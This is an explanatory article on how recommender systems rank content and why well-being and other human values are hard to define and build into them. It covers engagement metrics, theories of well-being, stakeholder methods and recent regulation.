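# Building well-being and other human values into recommender systems when stakeholders define them differently

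## How recommenders rank, and what well-being, values and stakeholders mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a search query. Recommenders fill social network feeds, the home screens of video and music services, the front pages of news apps and the suggestions in online shops. Most order items mainly by predicting what the person will do next, such as click, watch or share. Many researchers, and some of the companies that run these systems, want them to serve other goals too, such as users' well-being or fair exposure for little-known musicians. This is difficult partly for technical reasons and partly because a teenager, a parent, a video maker and the company behind the app may all favour "well-being" but mean different things by it. Software can act only on a meaning that somebody has turned into a quantity.

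### From a pool of items to a feed

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe a design that most large recommenders share. It starts with a pool of items, which may come from the operator itself (a news site), from publishers (a music service) or from anyone who posts (a social network). Human and automated moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. When a person opens the app, a fast, rough step called candidate generation cuts the pool, which can contain billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand. A slower model then scores each candidate using dozens or hundreds of signals about the item, the user and the context. Finally, many systems re-rank the top items by comparing them with one another, so that the feed isn't filled with clips on the same subject. According to *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training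 recommenders, this last stage usually handles diversity, fairness and monetization.

X, the social network that used to be Twitter, offers an unusually open view of such a system. It released the code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and X (2026) documented a revised version in May. Candidates come from two places: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that a similarity search turns up. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, then takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares and predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions. Some are welcome, such as liking the post or following its author. Others are signs of annoyance, such as muting the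 author or reporting the post. The ranking score is a weighted sum of these predictions:

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ × P(actionₖ | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, P(actionₖ | u, i) is the predicted probability that this user will take action k on this item, and wₖ is the weight for that action. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, which lower a post's score. The model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a separate step adds variety by lowering the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly. X also removes spam and gore after picking the top posts, so not all moderation happens at the start.

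Other services predict fewer things. The model behind the Disney+ homepage, which *DRanker* (2026) describes, estimates only an engagement score and the expected length of the engagement for each film or series. By contrast, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that full ranking formulas often have hundreds of terms beyond their core, which is typically a weighted sum like X's. Some of these terms, such as a score for how informative an item is, are unrelated to the viewer's likely behaviour. The paper's evidence comes partly from a workshop with people from seven large platforms.

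Making a recommender serve a new goal requires adding a rule about what enters the pool, adding a prediction, changing the weights, or constraining the final list. Data can train the predictions, but it can't settle how much a reply should count relative to a like until someone has said what the feed is for.

### Engagement, retention and value

Engagement means the actions users take on items in normal use, including clicks, comments and watch time. Retention means that people keep coming back, which companies measure with metrics such as daily active users. Platforms rank by predicted engagement in large part because doing so keeps people on the platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months, as Cunningham and colleagues recount.

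Clicks and retention can still diverge. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks dropped at first, but retention rose in the long run. The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" is therefore ambiguous, because a company can pursue retention as a firm-wide goal while ranking individual items for clicks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can maximise something. It may set daily active users as the goal for the whole firm, judge a team over six to twelve months by comparing users who got its new features with users who did not, decide whether to launch a feature based on a test of a week or two, and rank individual items by the probability of a click.

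Stray and colleagues define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", a definition they take from value-sensitive design, a tradition of building technology around what its stakeholders care about. Engineers also call the ranking formula a "value model", but there "value" just means a number. Engagement and retention are both different from value in the first sense. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that posts close to the limit of what the rules allow get more engagement even when people say afterwards that they dislike them. Coming back every day is also weak evidence that people value a platform. Stray and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people who took a break from social media, or who could set limits on their own future screen time, went on to use it less, which suggests that habit and poor self-control account for some of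 the usage.

To operationalise a value is to turn it into something that one can observe and compute. Suppose an operator values safety and decides that this means, among other things, protecting users from hate speech. Its staff now need a definition of hate speech precise enough for a human rater or a classifier to apply. People dispute every such definition, and each has side effects, but the operator has to choose one to build a working system. Whoever makes that choice has considerable power over what the recommender does. The result is almost always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about but never matches it exactly. Values also conflict with each other. For example, a platform that respects privacy should not try to infer that a user has a particular disease, even where an early warning would help that user.

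### What it is for a life to go well

Well-being is the hardest of these values to define, and philosophers have argued about it for more than two thousand years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the word to mean how well a life is going for the person who lives it, not how admirable the life is or how much good it does others. In 1984, Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three families, based on pleasure, satisfied desires, and a list of objective goods. His classification is now standard, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for replacing it with a more expansive one.

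An invented example helps distinguish the families. A video app has teenage and adult users. One evening it shows a seventeen-year-old an hour of comedy clips. She laughs a lot and keeps swiping. For months she has wanted to learn the guitar, and the app has good guitar lessons, but it ranks them far below the comedy because she rarely clicks on them.

A hedonist holds that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the classic source of the view, valued a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. By that standard the evening went well, unless the clips later deprived her of more pleasure than they gave her at the time. The most famous objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as those of writing a great novel, without your knowing that none of it was real. Nozick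 thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. Hedonists reply that people get the most pleasure when they pursue other things for their own sake, so it is useful to believe that those things matter in themselves, even if only pleasure does.

Desire theorists say that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Economists adopted this idea because choices can reveal preferences, whereas pleasure is private and hard to compare. A recommender that treats watch time as evidence of what people want relies on much the same idea, and the girl did want each next clip. Parfit's counterexample to counting every desire is a drug that gives no pleasure, causes a strong craving every morning, and is free and always available. Someone who takes it satisfies one more strong desire every day but is no better off.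 Later versions of the theory therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to the desires one would have with full information. On such a version, the girl's wish to play the guitar outranks her wish for another clip, and the evening went badly.

On an objective list theory, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The comedy hour brought her little of either, so on this view it did her little good. That verdict would stand even if she had never been interested in the guitar, whereas a desire theorist would then have to reverse theirs. The usual complaint is that the theory is elitist, which is a practical problem for anyone designing a product. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks who gets to decide what goes on the list, and whether one may disregard the preferences of people who disagree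 with it. Defenders can reply that autonomy may itself be on the list, and that one can believe poetry is good for people without believing that anyone should push it on them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in exercising human capacities well, as a fourth family of theories, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as one explanation of why things belong on the list.

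These disputes quickly become engineering disputes. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) is a satirical dialogue in which a technology company's executives argue over cat videos and poetry while looking for a single metric. The libertarian would track what people choose and occasionally ask them whether they are doing what they most want to be doing. The behavioural researcher would have users look back over their past activities and would minimise regret. The ethicist would rely on the experience of older, similar users, or on a philosophy or religion that the user picks. The problem is real, because each of these approaches could order the same user's feed differently.

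Psychologists divide well-being differently. Guidelines from the OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation that advises national statistics offices, separate subjective well-being into three components. Affect is how a person feels at a particular time. Life evaluation is her considered judgement of her life or some part of it. Eudaimonia is her sense that she is functioning well, meaning that what she does is worthwhile and that she is competent, autonomous and growing. If asked about her evening, the seventeen-year-old might report a cheerful mood, an opinion of her life that has hardly changed, and a nagging feeling that she wasted her time.

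These components do not match the philosophers' theories one to one. The "hedonic" tradition in psychology, as *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) describes it, covers satisfaction with life as well as emotions, so it is wider than the philosopher's hedonism. Eudaimonia in the OECD sense is still a perception. A survey could find that the girl feels she is developing as a musician, but an objective list theorist would want to know whether she can play. The OECD treats all three components as one part of a broader well-being that also includes health, income, safety and social connections. Which part matters most depends on the product, and there is no agreed procedure for choosing.

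### Whose values, and which goals

A stakeholder is anyone whom the recommender affects. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) sorts stakeholders into six types. Consumers receive the recommendations, and providers create or supply the items. Upstream parties have an interest in an item without supplying it, such as a songwriter who earns royalties from another artist's recording. Downstream parties are affected by the consumer's choice. If a system suggests children's books to teachers, the teachers are the consumers, while the children who read the books, and their parents, are downstream. The system stakeholder is the organisation that runs the recommender. Third parties never use the recommender but have an interest in what it does. Examples include an agency that polices discrimination in hiring and, from Stray and colleagues, the residents of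 an obscure place to which a recommender suddenly sends crowds.

Burke and colleagues use an imaginary music service to illustrate what five of these parties might want and how one might measure it. The table gives a selection.

| Party | Goals | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Artist or songwriter (upstream) | Income, recognition | Royalties, exposure, inclusion in playlists |
| Music label (provider) | Income, market development | Revenue, consumption trends |
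| Streaming service (system) | Income, customer loyalty | Revenue, retention |
| Listener (consumer) | Enjoyment, well-being, personal development | Ratings, reviews, music knowledge, sharing |
| Concert venue (downstream) | Income, planning its schedule | Ticket sales, feedback from concertgoers |

Well-being is listed among the listener's goals, but none of the four measures beside it would show how the listener's life is going. The categories aren't fixed either, since the artist is an upstream party here but a provider elsewhere in the same article. The parties' goals can also conflict. A service may earn more by favouring popular songs, which makes it harder for unknown musicians to find listeners. Spotify says on its page about recommendations that it puts listener satisfaction first, but that the cost of content may in some cases influence what it recommends.

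Burke and colleagues keep values, goals and metrics apart. A value is general and can apply in any field. A goal is what the value comes to in a particular setting, and it is specific enough to check. A metric is a number that serves as a proxy for progress towards the goal. In their worked example, a musician values connection with a community, and also income. In the setting of a streaming service both lead to the goal of building an audience. Real audiences take a long time to grow, so the metric has to be something that shows up sooner. Let Aᵣ be the existing audience of artist r, meaning all users who played the artist's tracks more than some minimum number of times in the past month. Let n be the number of people outside that audience who got a recommendation for one of the artist's songs and listened to it to the end. The metric is then

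mᵣ = n / |Aᵣ|

where |Aᵣ| is the size of the audience. A musician with 2,000 regular listeners and 300 such newcomers scores 0.15. A low score could worry a musician who is starting out, while a superstar, whom most listeners already know, can ignore it. A high score shows that the service is introducing the music to receptive strangers, but not that any of them will come back. The formula also behaves oddly at the bottom of the scale, where a musician with ten regular listeners and thirty newcomers scores 3, twenty times as much as the first one, and a musician with no audience yet has no score at all.

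## Why working definitions are missing

A streaming service could already compute the audience metric for musicians, but most of the values that people want from recommenders have not yet been defined precisely enough to compute. News is a good example, because news organisations have journalistic values to uphold and researchers have tried for years to build those values into software.

### What researchers name and what they measure

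In *Where are the Values?*, Bauer, Bagchi and colleagues reviewed the research on news recommenders. In April 2022 they searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, for English-language articles and conference papers with "news recommendation", "news personalization" or a close variant in the title or keywords. The search returned 609 papers. They excluded those that dealt only with click-through rates or accuracy (how well a system predicts what a reader will click on or how highly she will rate it), along with dissertations, project proposals and papers about producing news. That left 244 papers, which they cut to 183 after reading them in full.

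Each of the 183 therefore deals with some value other than accuracy. The reviewers counted 40 values and sorted them into five groups. The "standard" group contains diversity, novelty, coverage and popularity. "Responsibility" includes privacy, transparency and autonomy, "user experience" includes serendipity and emotion, and "editorial" includes democracy, objectivity and how recent a story is. A small "technical" group includes scalability. Well-being is not one of the 40. The closest values are emotion, which came up 15 times, and user satisfaction, which came up nine.

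In their tests, researchers mostly went back to measuring accuracy. Measures from the accuracy family appeared 115 times in the sample, followed by nDCG, which checks whether relevant items sit near the top of the list (25 times), and click-through rate (20 times). The gap between the values papers named and what they measured is easiest to see with diversity. It was by far the most popular value, addressed by 34 of the papers that built an algorithm, yet only 11 papers in the whole sample used its usual measure, intra-list similarity, which scores how alike the items in a list are. Some of the diversity papers may have used a rarer measure, and Bauer and colleagues do not count the papers that named a value and then tested accuracy alone. Their data therefore give no exact percentage for the gap, but they are fairly clear evidence that it exists.

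The tests also rarely involved readers. Offline evaluation, which checks a system's predictions against historical data, appeared 73 times, compared with 18 for evaluation on a live service. Only five papers relied on interviews, and only one interviewed people who read the news. The values that researchers studied most were often ones a computer can already handle, such as recency, which it can calculate from an article's timestamp. Recency came up 39 times and location 19 times, but democracy, which has no database field, came up only ten times and objectivity six.

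The review stops in 2022 and covers only news, but the complaint is still current. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, write that mainstream recommenders "generally lack a principled account of user welfare". They propose one for outings: an app should suggest a restaurant across town only if the chance that the meal will be worth the journey exceeds some threshold, and otherwise suggest something safer or nothing. In their simulation, this left travellers better off than ordinary ranking did. This was possible because the programmers had given each synthetic traveller preferences from which they could calculate how much any outing was worth, which a real app would have to find out.

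### Disagreement, delay and money

Working definitions of well-being may be missing because theories of it conflict, and engineers can hardly compute something that people define differently. The disagreement also harms research. According to Stray and colleagues, studies of social media have produced conflicting results partly because they measured well-being differently, using self-esteem, life satisfaction, civic engagement and even satisfaction with the product.

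Disagreement explains why there is no definition that everybody uses, but not why a particular company hasn't picked one. Disagreement doesn't usually stop people from building things. People argue just as hard about hate speech, yet platforms have classifiers for it, and governments measure well-being without having settled the philosophy. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) point out in *What are you optimizing for?* that public policy already uses suites of well-being metrics, and that a standard from the IEEE, an engineers' association, collects many of those that suit AI systems.

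Delay is a more serious obstacle. A launch test may last a week or two, but well-being changes over months or years. Stray and colleagues list optimising for such long-term outcomes as a major open problem. The effects are also small. Stray and colleagues cite one study that followed people over time and linked social media use to a fall in self-reported mental health of 5% to 8% of a standard deviation. A team that changes one weight in a ranking formula is trying to detect a fraction of that effect, and most studies can't separate the recommender from everything else on the platform, such as what a user's friends post. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, make much the same complaint about training chatbots on users' immediate reactions.

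Like well-being, retention takes a long time to measure, but companies pursue it by finding early signals that predict which users will come back. They could do the same for well-being if they had decided what to predict. The delay makes a definition of well-being harder to test, but it doesn't prevent companies from writing one.

Money is another reason working definitions are missing. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm, but that engagement always falls when they get a chronological one. Companies that sell advertising lose income when engagement falls. A precise definition of well-being could also be awkward for a company, because it might find that its product scores badly.

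Commercial incentives are surely part of the explanation, but they can't be all of it. The most prolific authors in the news review work at universities and have no advertising to sell, yet their field also relied on accuracy. The BBC, a public broadcaster, has lacked a metric for its values too. Data availability probably matters as much. Platforms collect many orders of magnitude more behavioural data than survey answers, so clicks are the data everyone has.

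### Fixing one problem at a time

Working definitions may also be missing because of how companies repair their recommenders. Clickbait was one of the first problems they recognised. Early systems ranked items by the probability of a click, which rewarded misleading headlines. Engineers at Yahoo and Facebook responded by measuring how long people stayed on a page before coming back, and Facebook also compared how often people clicked on a post with how often they shared it. These simple metrics couldn't capture clickbait, even though the concept is fairly uncontroversial, so most large platforms switched to classifiers trained on examples that people had labelled as clickbait.

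In their 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues found the same three steps in many cases. Staff notice a bad outcome and name a concept for it. They operationalise the concept, usually by having people label examples and training a model on the labels. Then they adjust the recommender to show more or less of whatever the model detects. This process works and has produced many working definitions, but each round takes months if not years, and it often begins only after a problem has become widespread. It also favours the problems that designers and their friends notice. Fixing one problem can also cause another. For example, switching from optimising for clicks to optimising for time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

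This process mostly produces a list of bad kinds of item, and well-being doesn't fit on such a list. None of the comedy clips the seventeen-year-old watched for an hour is clickbait, hateful or false, and all of them would pass every classifier. If something went wrong that evening, it was in the hour as a whole and in the guitar lesson she never saw. A company could remove every category of bad content it can name and still have no idea what to recommend instead. Stray and colleagues make this point about engagement in their 2022 paper, arguing that a recommender has to optimise something, so anyone who says it shouldn't optimise engagement has to say what it should optimise instead.

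### Engagement as a ready-made definition

The best explanation seems to be that operators didn't notice they lacked a definition because they thought engagement gave them one. Stray and colleagues describe engagement as behaviour that people think correlates with value to someone, so it starts out as a guess. In practice, operators go from this guess to the economists' idea that choices reveal preferences. If that is true, a longer session means a happier user, and no further definition is needed.

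*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can go wrong even for a platform that cares only about its users. It compares such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill.

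Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. "System 2" thinks ahead, and the authors treat its preferences as the person's real ones. "System 1" is impulsive. The user goes through a stream of items one at a time, and four numbers determine what happens:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time that one item takes.
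- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding anything. The authors call this moreishness.

A session then has two parts. In the first, system 2 is still getting something out of the content. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net value of v̄ − W. Eventually system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook system 1. That tail lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs her W. Adding up the two parts gives

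expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 predicts this and she doesn't open the app. For example, suppose W is 1 and v̄ is 1.5.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Moreish | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
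| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Holds her real interest for longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but in one the user gets nothing out of the app, and in the other she does better than in any other row. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it makes the content in the fourth row any more moreish, she quits, so engagement climbs steadily with moreishness and then drops to zero. The authors prove that whenever a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, session length peaks exactly where the user's net value reaches zero.

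Moreish content can still be good for users. Videos that grab people may also be more worth watching, and if v̄ rises enough along with p, the user does best at some moderate level of moreishness. Engagement is a good guide only up to that level. The model doesn't prove that this happens on any real platform, since it contains no data and real companies see much more than session length. It also treats the reflective self as the real one, which is an old point of dispute. A hedonist might reply that the girl laughed for an hour and that her later regrets are just one more feeling. But the model weakens the view that bad incentives explain everything, because its platform aims only to help.

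Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, take the idea from how long people stay to which items they pick. Each item has some enrichment, which is what the person really gets from it, and some temptation, which is its pull at the moment of choice. People choose the option with the highest

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to enrichment when choosing. There is always an outside option too, such as another app or going to bed. Suppose the video app has a home screen from which the seventeen-year-old picks, that her λ is 0.3, and that the scores are as follows (the numbers are again invented).

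| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full guitar course | 8 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Short tutorial for a song she likes | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Comedy clips | 3 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Another app (outside option) | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |

If the home screen offers only the guitar course, she goes to the other app and gets an enrichment of 1, so recommending whatever is best for people can fail badly. If it offers comedy alongside anything else, she picks the comedy and gets 3. The best choice is to offer the tutorial without the comedy, which gets her 6. One author once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later.

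The answer depends on what she would otherwise do. If she would otherwise be asleep, and sleep has an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1, its choice score is 3.4. She would still choose the tutorial, and would be worse off than if the app had shown her nothing tempting. Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform does best by repeatedly adding whichever item raises expected enrichment most, given what the person might do instead. The proof assumes that the platform knows everyone's enrichment and temptation scores. To estimate these scores, the researchers assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. In simulations and on MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, their method beat methods that ignore temptation. They think it suits services like Netflix, where people pick from a menu, better than social feeds, where people look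 at almost everything on the screen.

The model leaves the definition of enrichment open by design. It can be what people say they prefer, their long-term benefit or some other intrinsic value, so someone still has to supply a definition of well-being.

### How far engagement and stated preference diverged on Twitter

Models can show that engagement might mislead, but not how much it does. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through a website for paid online work. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, while the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read all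 of these tweets in random order and said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan and how hostile the tweet was. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

The table gives the average difference between the engagement-based ranking and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

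| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for definitions. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's picks, so engagement was some guide to what they wanted. For political tweets, the preference was reversed. A company that looked only at the average would have concluded that engagement was an adequate proxy.

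The researchers also built an alternative feed for each person, using the ten tweets that person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own feed, mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. So stated preference is not a neutral replacement for engagement either, though a platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would be glad to read.

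The study surveyed people at one point in time, so it can't show whether participants' worse opinion of their political opponents lasts. Its participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between political camps. X has since replaced the system they audited, so the results describe its ranking in 2023. Still, the study shows that a large, mature platform could rank by engagement and, for one important kind of content, give people less of what they said they wanted.

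### Legal duties without a definition

Legislators have not supplied a definition either. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks their services create, including "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". Under Article 35, they must reduce the risks they find, if necessary by changing their recommenders. The Act defines "recommender system" but not "well-being", so each company has to decide what the term means when it assesses these risks.

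Article 28 separately requires platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to do so. They advise platforms to rely more on what young users say they want to see than on how they behave, and to switch off features such as autoplay and push notifications by default. This advice is useful to engineers because they can check whether autoplay is off. But it is a list of features, and a platform could follow it without learning how its teenage users are doing.

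The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta in May 2024, in both cases partly over designs that may be addictive. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender broke the Act. TikTok disputed the findings, which it can answer before the Commission reaches a decision. The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. A product team may treat frequent opening as a sign of success, while the regulator treats it as a sign of compulsive use, and these engagement data alone can't show which of them is right.

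Australia has chosen to regulate who decides a user's default feed. Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) announced draft legislation in September that would require social media platforms to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed, with or without personalised recommendations. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reported that Parliament passed the framework on 25 November with a 12-month transition period. Users who want the algorithm can keep it, so Hutchinson overstated the plan by describing it as a switch to chronological defaults. Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026) reported that most experts would have preferred algorithmic feeds to be off unless people turn them on. The bill set fines of up to A$109 million.

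A platform can obey this rule without anyone deciding what well-being is. That makes the rule easy to enforce, but it also means users who choose the personalised feed get whatever the company was already optimising for. The chronological feed ranks newer posts higher, and nobody defends recency as a definition of well-being.

### The case against a single definition

Some researchers doubt that a shared definition would be possible or welcome. Stray and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "there is no single definition of value" to which recommenders should adhere, because philosophers have not settled the matter, people in a free society disagree about it politically, and what is valuable depends heavily on context. For example, a good recommendation in a fitness app may be a terrible one on a news site.

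Interviews with people who work in news support the point about context. Bauer and colleagues cite a study of Dutch and Swiss newspapers which found that organisations, and even individual journalists, interpret the same values differently. The study concluded that each newsroom should work out its own core values before building them into a recommender. Another objection is that steering what people read can conflict with their freedom to choose, even for a good purpose, and more so when the purpose is to benefit society rather than the reader. A single official definition of well-being, built into every feed, would also give whoever sets it a power that is now divided among operators.

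These are good arguments against one definition for everybody, but much weaker arguments for having none. A recommender without a stated definition still ranks items, so its weights determine what it favors even though nobody has defended them. Narrow, local definitions are also possible. For example, Spotify has counted a playlist as "fair" if it includes artists at different levels of popularity. One can object that this leaves out how much the artists earn, but the definition is specific enough to dispute, and a programmer can check whether a playlist meets it.

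The drawback of local definitions is that nobody can compare the results. If one video app takes well-being to mean that teenagers don't regret their evenings, and another takes it to mean that they sleep enough, both may report success to the same regulator. Stray and colleagues argue against a single definition but accept that this is a problem. They call for standard evaluation protocols within each domain, and they note that many values are widely shared, even though no complete list is.

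## Finding out what each group means

If each app or newsroom is to define well-being for itself, someone has to find out what the people concerned mean by the word. Value-sensitive design, the tradition from which Stray and colleagues took their definition of a value, has a procedure for this. *Translating the value of well-being into design features of social media platforms* (Figueroa, Marin and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. Designers first work out on paper which values are at stake and for whom. They then study how those people understand the values. Finally, they look at which features of the product support or hinder those values. They return to an earlier part when they learn something that changes it. For a recommender, this means listing everyone the system affects, sorting them, recruiting some of them, finding out what they care about, and translating the answers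 into features.

### Listing and sorting the people affected

KInIT, a Slovak research institute, worked through these steps with an e-commerce company in a project called HERMES, which began in July 2024. The project page, KInIT's *HERMES*, starts from only three groups: the recommender's operator, consumers and producers. Kompan, in *Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS*, reports that the researchers refined their list of stakeholders with a questionnaire and a workshop. They then sorted the groups into four categories, based on how strongly the recommender might affect what each group values and how much influence each group had over the recommender's design. They gave priority in recruiting to people whom the system affects strongly but whom designers rarely hear from.

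The invented video app shows why the sorting is useful. The operator's staff have nearly all the influence. Creators depend on the app for income, and the popular ones can complain in public or move to a competitor. Teenagers spend their evenings on it, but they influence it only through what they tap. Parents are affected too, but many have no account and so don't appear in the data. Staff who list the stakeholders from the office might well include advertisers and forget parents.

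Designers usually write the first list of stakeholders, so it will reflect whom they already have in mind. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, suggest asking the first people recruited who else should be there. They also note that stakeholders can start a project themselves, for example when a collective of artists wants a recommender to help buyers find its members' work. Inviting everyone is expensive, however. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* allows a smaller group to do the work if it records its choices so that it can account for them later.

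### From a value to a feature

The usual tool for the last step is the values hierarchy of Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology. Delft Design for Values (2018) describes how engineers use it to translate values into norms and norms into design requirements. A norm is something people should do or be able to expect, and a requirement is specific enough to build. HERMES added a fourth level for technical solutions.

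Building a hierarchy takes two kinds of work, which van de Poel calls conceptualisation and specification in slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals. To conceptualise a value is to clarify what it means in general, and to specify it is to make it definite enough to guide decisions in a particular setting. A philosopher can conceptualise a value without having used a video app, but specifying it for one requires knowledge of the app and its users.

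Figueroa and colleagues think researchers should start in the middle of the hierarchy. People rarely use words like "well-being" when they talk about their phones, and their answers to direct questions about such abstractions are easy to misread. It is easier to get them to say what should or shouldn't happen. One young participant in their study complained that an app kept sending notifications about someone the participant hardly knew, even after the participant had switched them off. The researchers inferred a wish for control from remarks like this, and could also work down from them to a feature.

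Suppose the operator of the video app asks four groups what well-being on the app means to them. The answers below are invented, as are the norms and requirements derived from them.

| Group | What they mean by well-being | Norm | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | Enjoyable time that they don't regret | An evening on the app shouldn't leave people wishing they had spent it differently | Ranking takes account of what users think of their evening afterwards |
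| Parents | Sleep and schoolwork | The app shouldn't compete with bedtime or homework | No autoplay or notifications for under-18s after 10 p.m. on school nights |
| Creators | Steady and fair reach | Good videos should find viewers, and a creator's audience shouldn't collapse without explanation | Every new video gets a minimum number of showings |
| Operator | People returning by choice | People should come back because they decided to | Visits that follow a notification count separately from other visits |

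When the groups talk about well-being, they have different people in mind. Teenagers are thinking of their own evenings, parents of their children, and creators of their own working lives. The operator is thinking of its customers, but its definition also suits its business.

Every step down the hierarchy requires a choice. A parent's concern about sleep could lead to a curfew, a reminder, or calmer videos late at night. Recording the steps makes these choices visible but doesn't show that they are right. In Figueroa and colleagues' own hierarchy for authenticity, for example, the norms are that a platform should promote sincere expression and the sharing of genuine content, and one of the requirements they discuss is to remove visible counts of likes and comments. Yet their young participants didn't think likes were bad in themselves. They cared about why somebody had posted and how much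 weight people gave to the numbers. The participants also agreed that limits on screen time could be useful, but some thought the government might set them and others wanted to set their own.

### Ratings, interviews, workshops and co-design

The easiest way to find out what people value is to give them a list of values and ask them to rate each one. Stray and colleagues compiled such a list from a survey of AI ethics documents, a large user research project at the BBC and two IEEE documents, and added ideas from the ethics of care and from African philosophical traditions that stress the bonds between people. They took the list to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with about 100 member organisations from universities, industry, civil society and the media. About 40 people from these organisations each chose a type of recommender, such as social media or a news aggregator, and rated how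 important each value was for it. Participants discussed the values in small groups at a workshop, and Stray and colleagues then revised the list and its definitions.

The 40 interested professionals were a sensible group to ask for a reasonable list of relevant values, which was the aim, rather than a universal one, but their answers can't show what the public wants. HERMES took 31 values from the list and had every participant rate them from one to five, which produced a top ten for each group. The values that people connected to a Slovak shop could rate therefore depended largely on what policy documents and experts had mentioned several years earlier.

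Ratings don't show what people would give up, because a parent can give both sleep and a child's independence a five. They also don't show whether two people who gave the same rating had the same thing in mind. HERMES dealt with the first problem by using the top-ten lists to write scenarios in which several values conflicted. It also left room in the discussions for values that weren't on the list.

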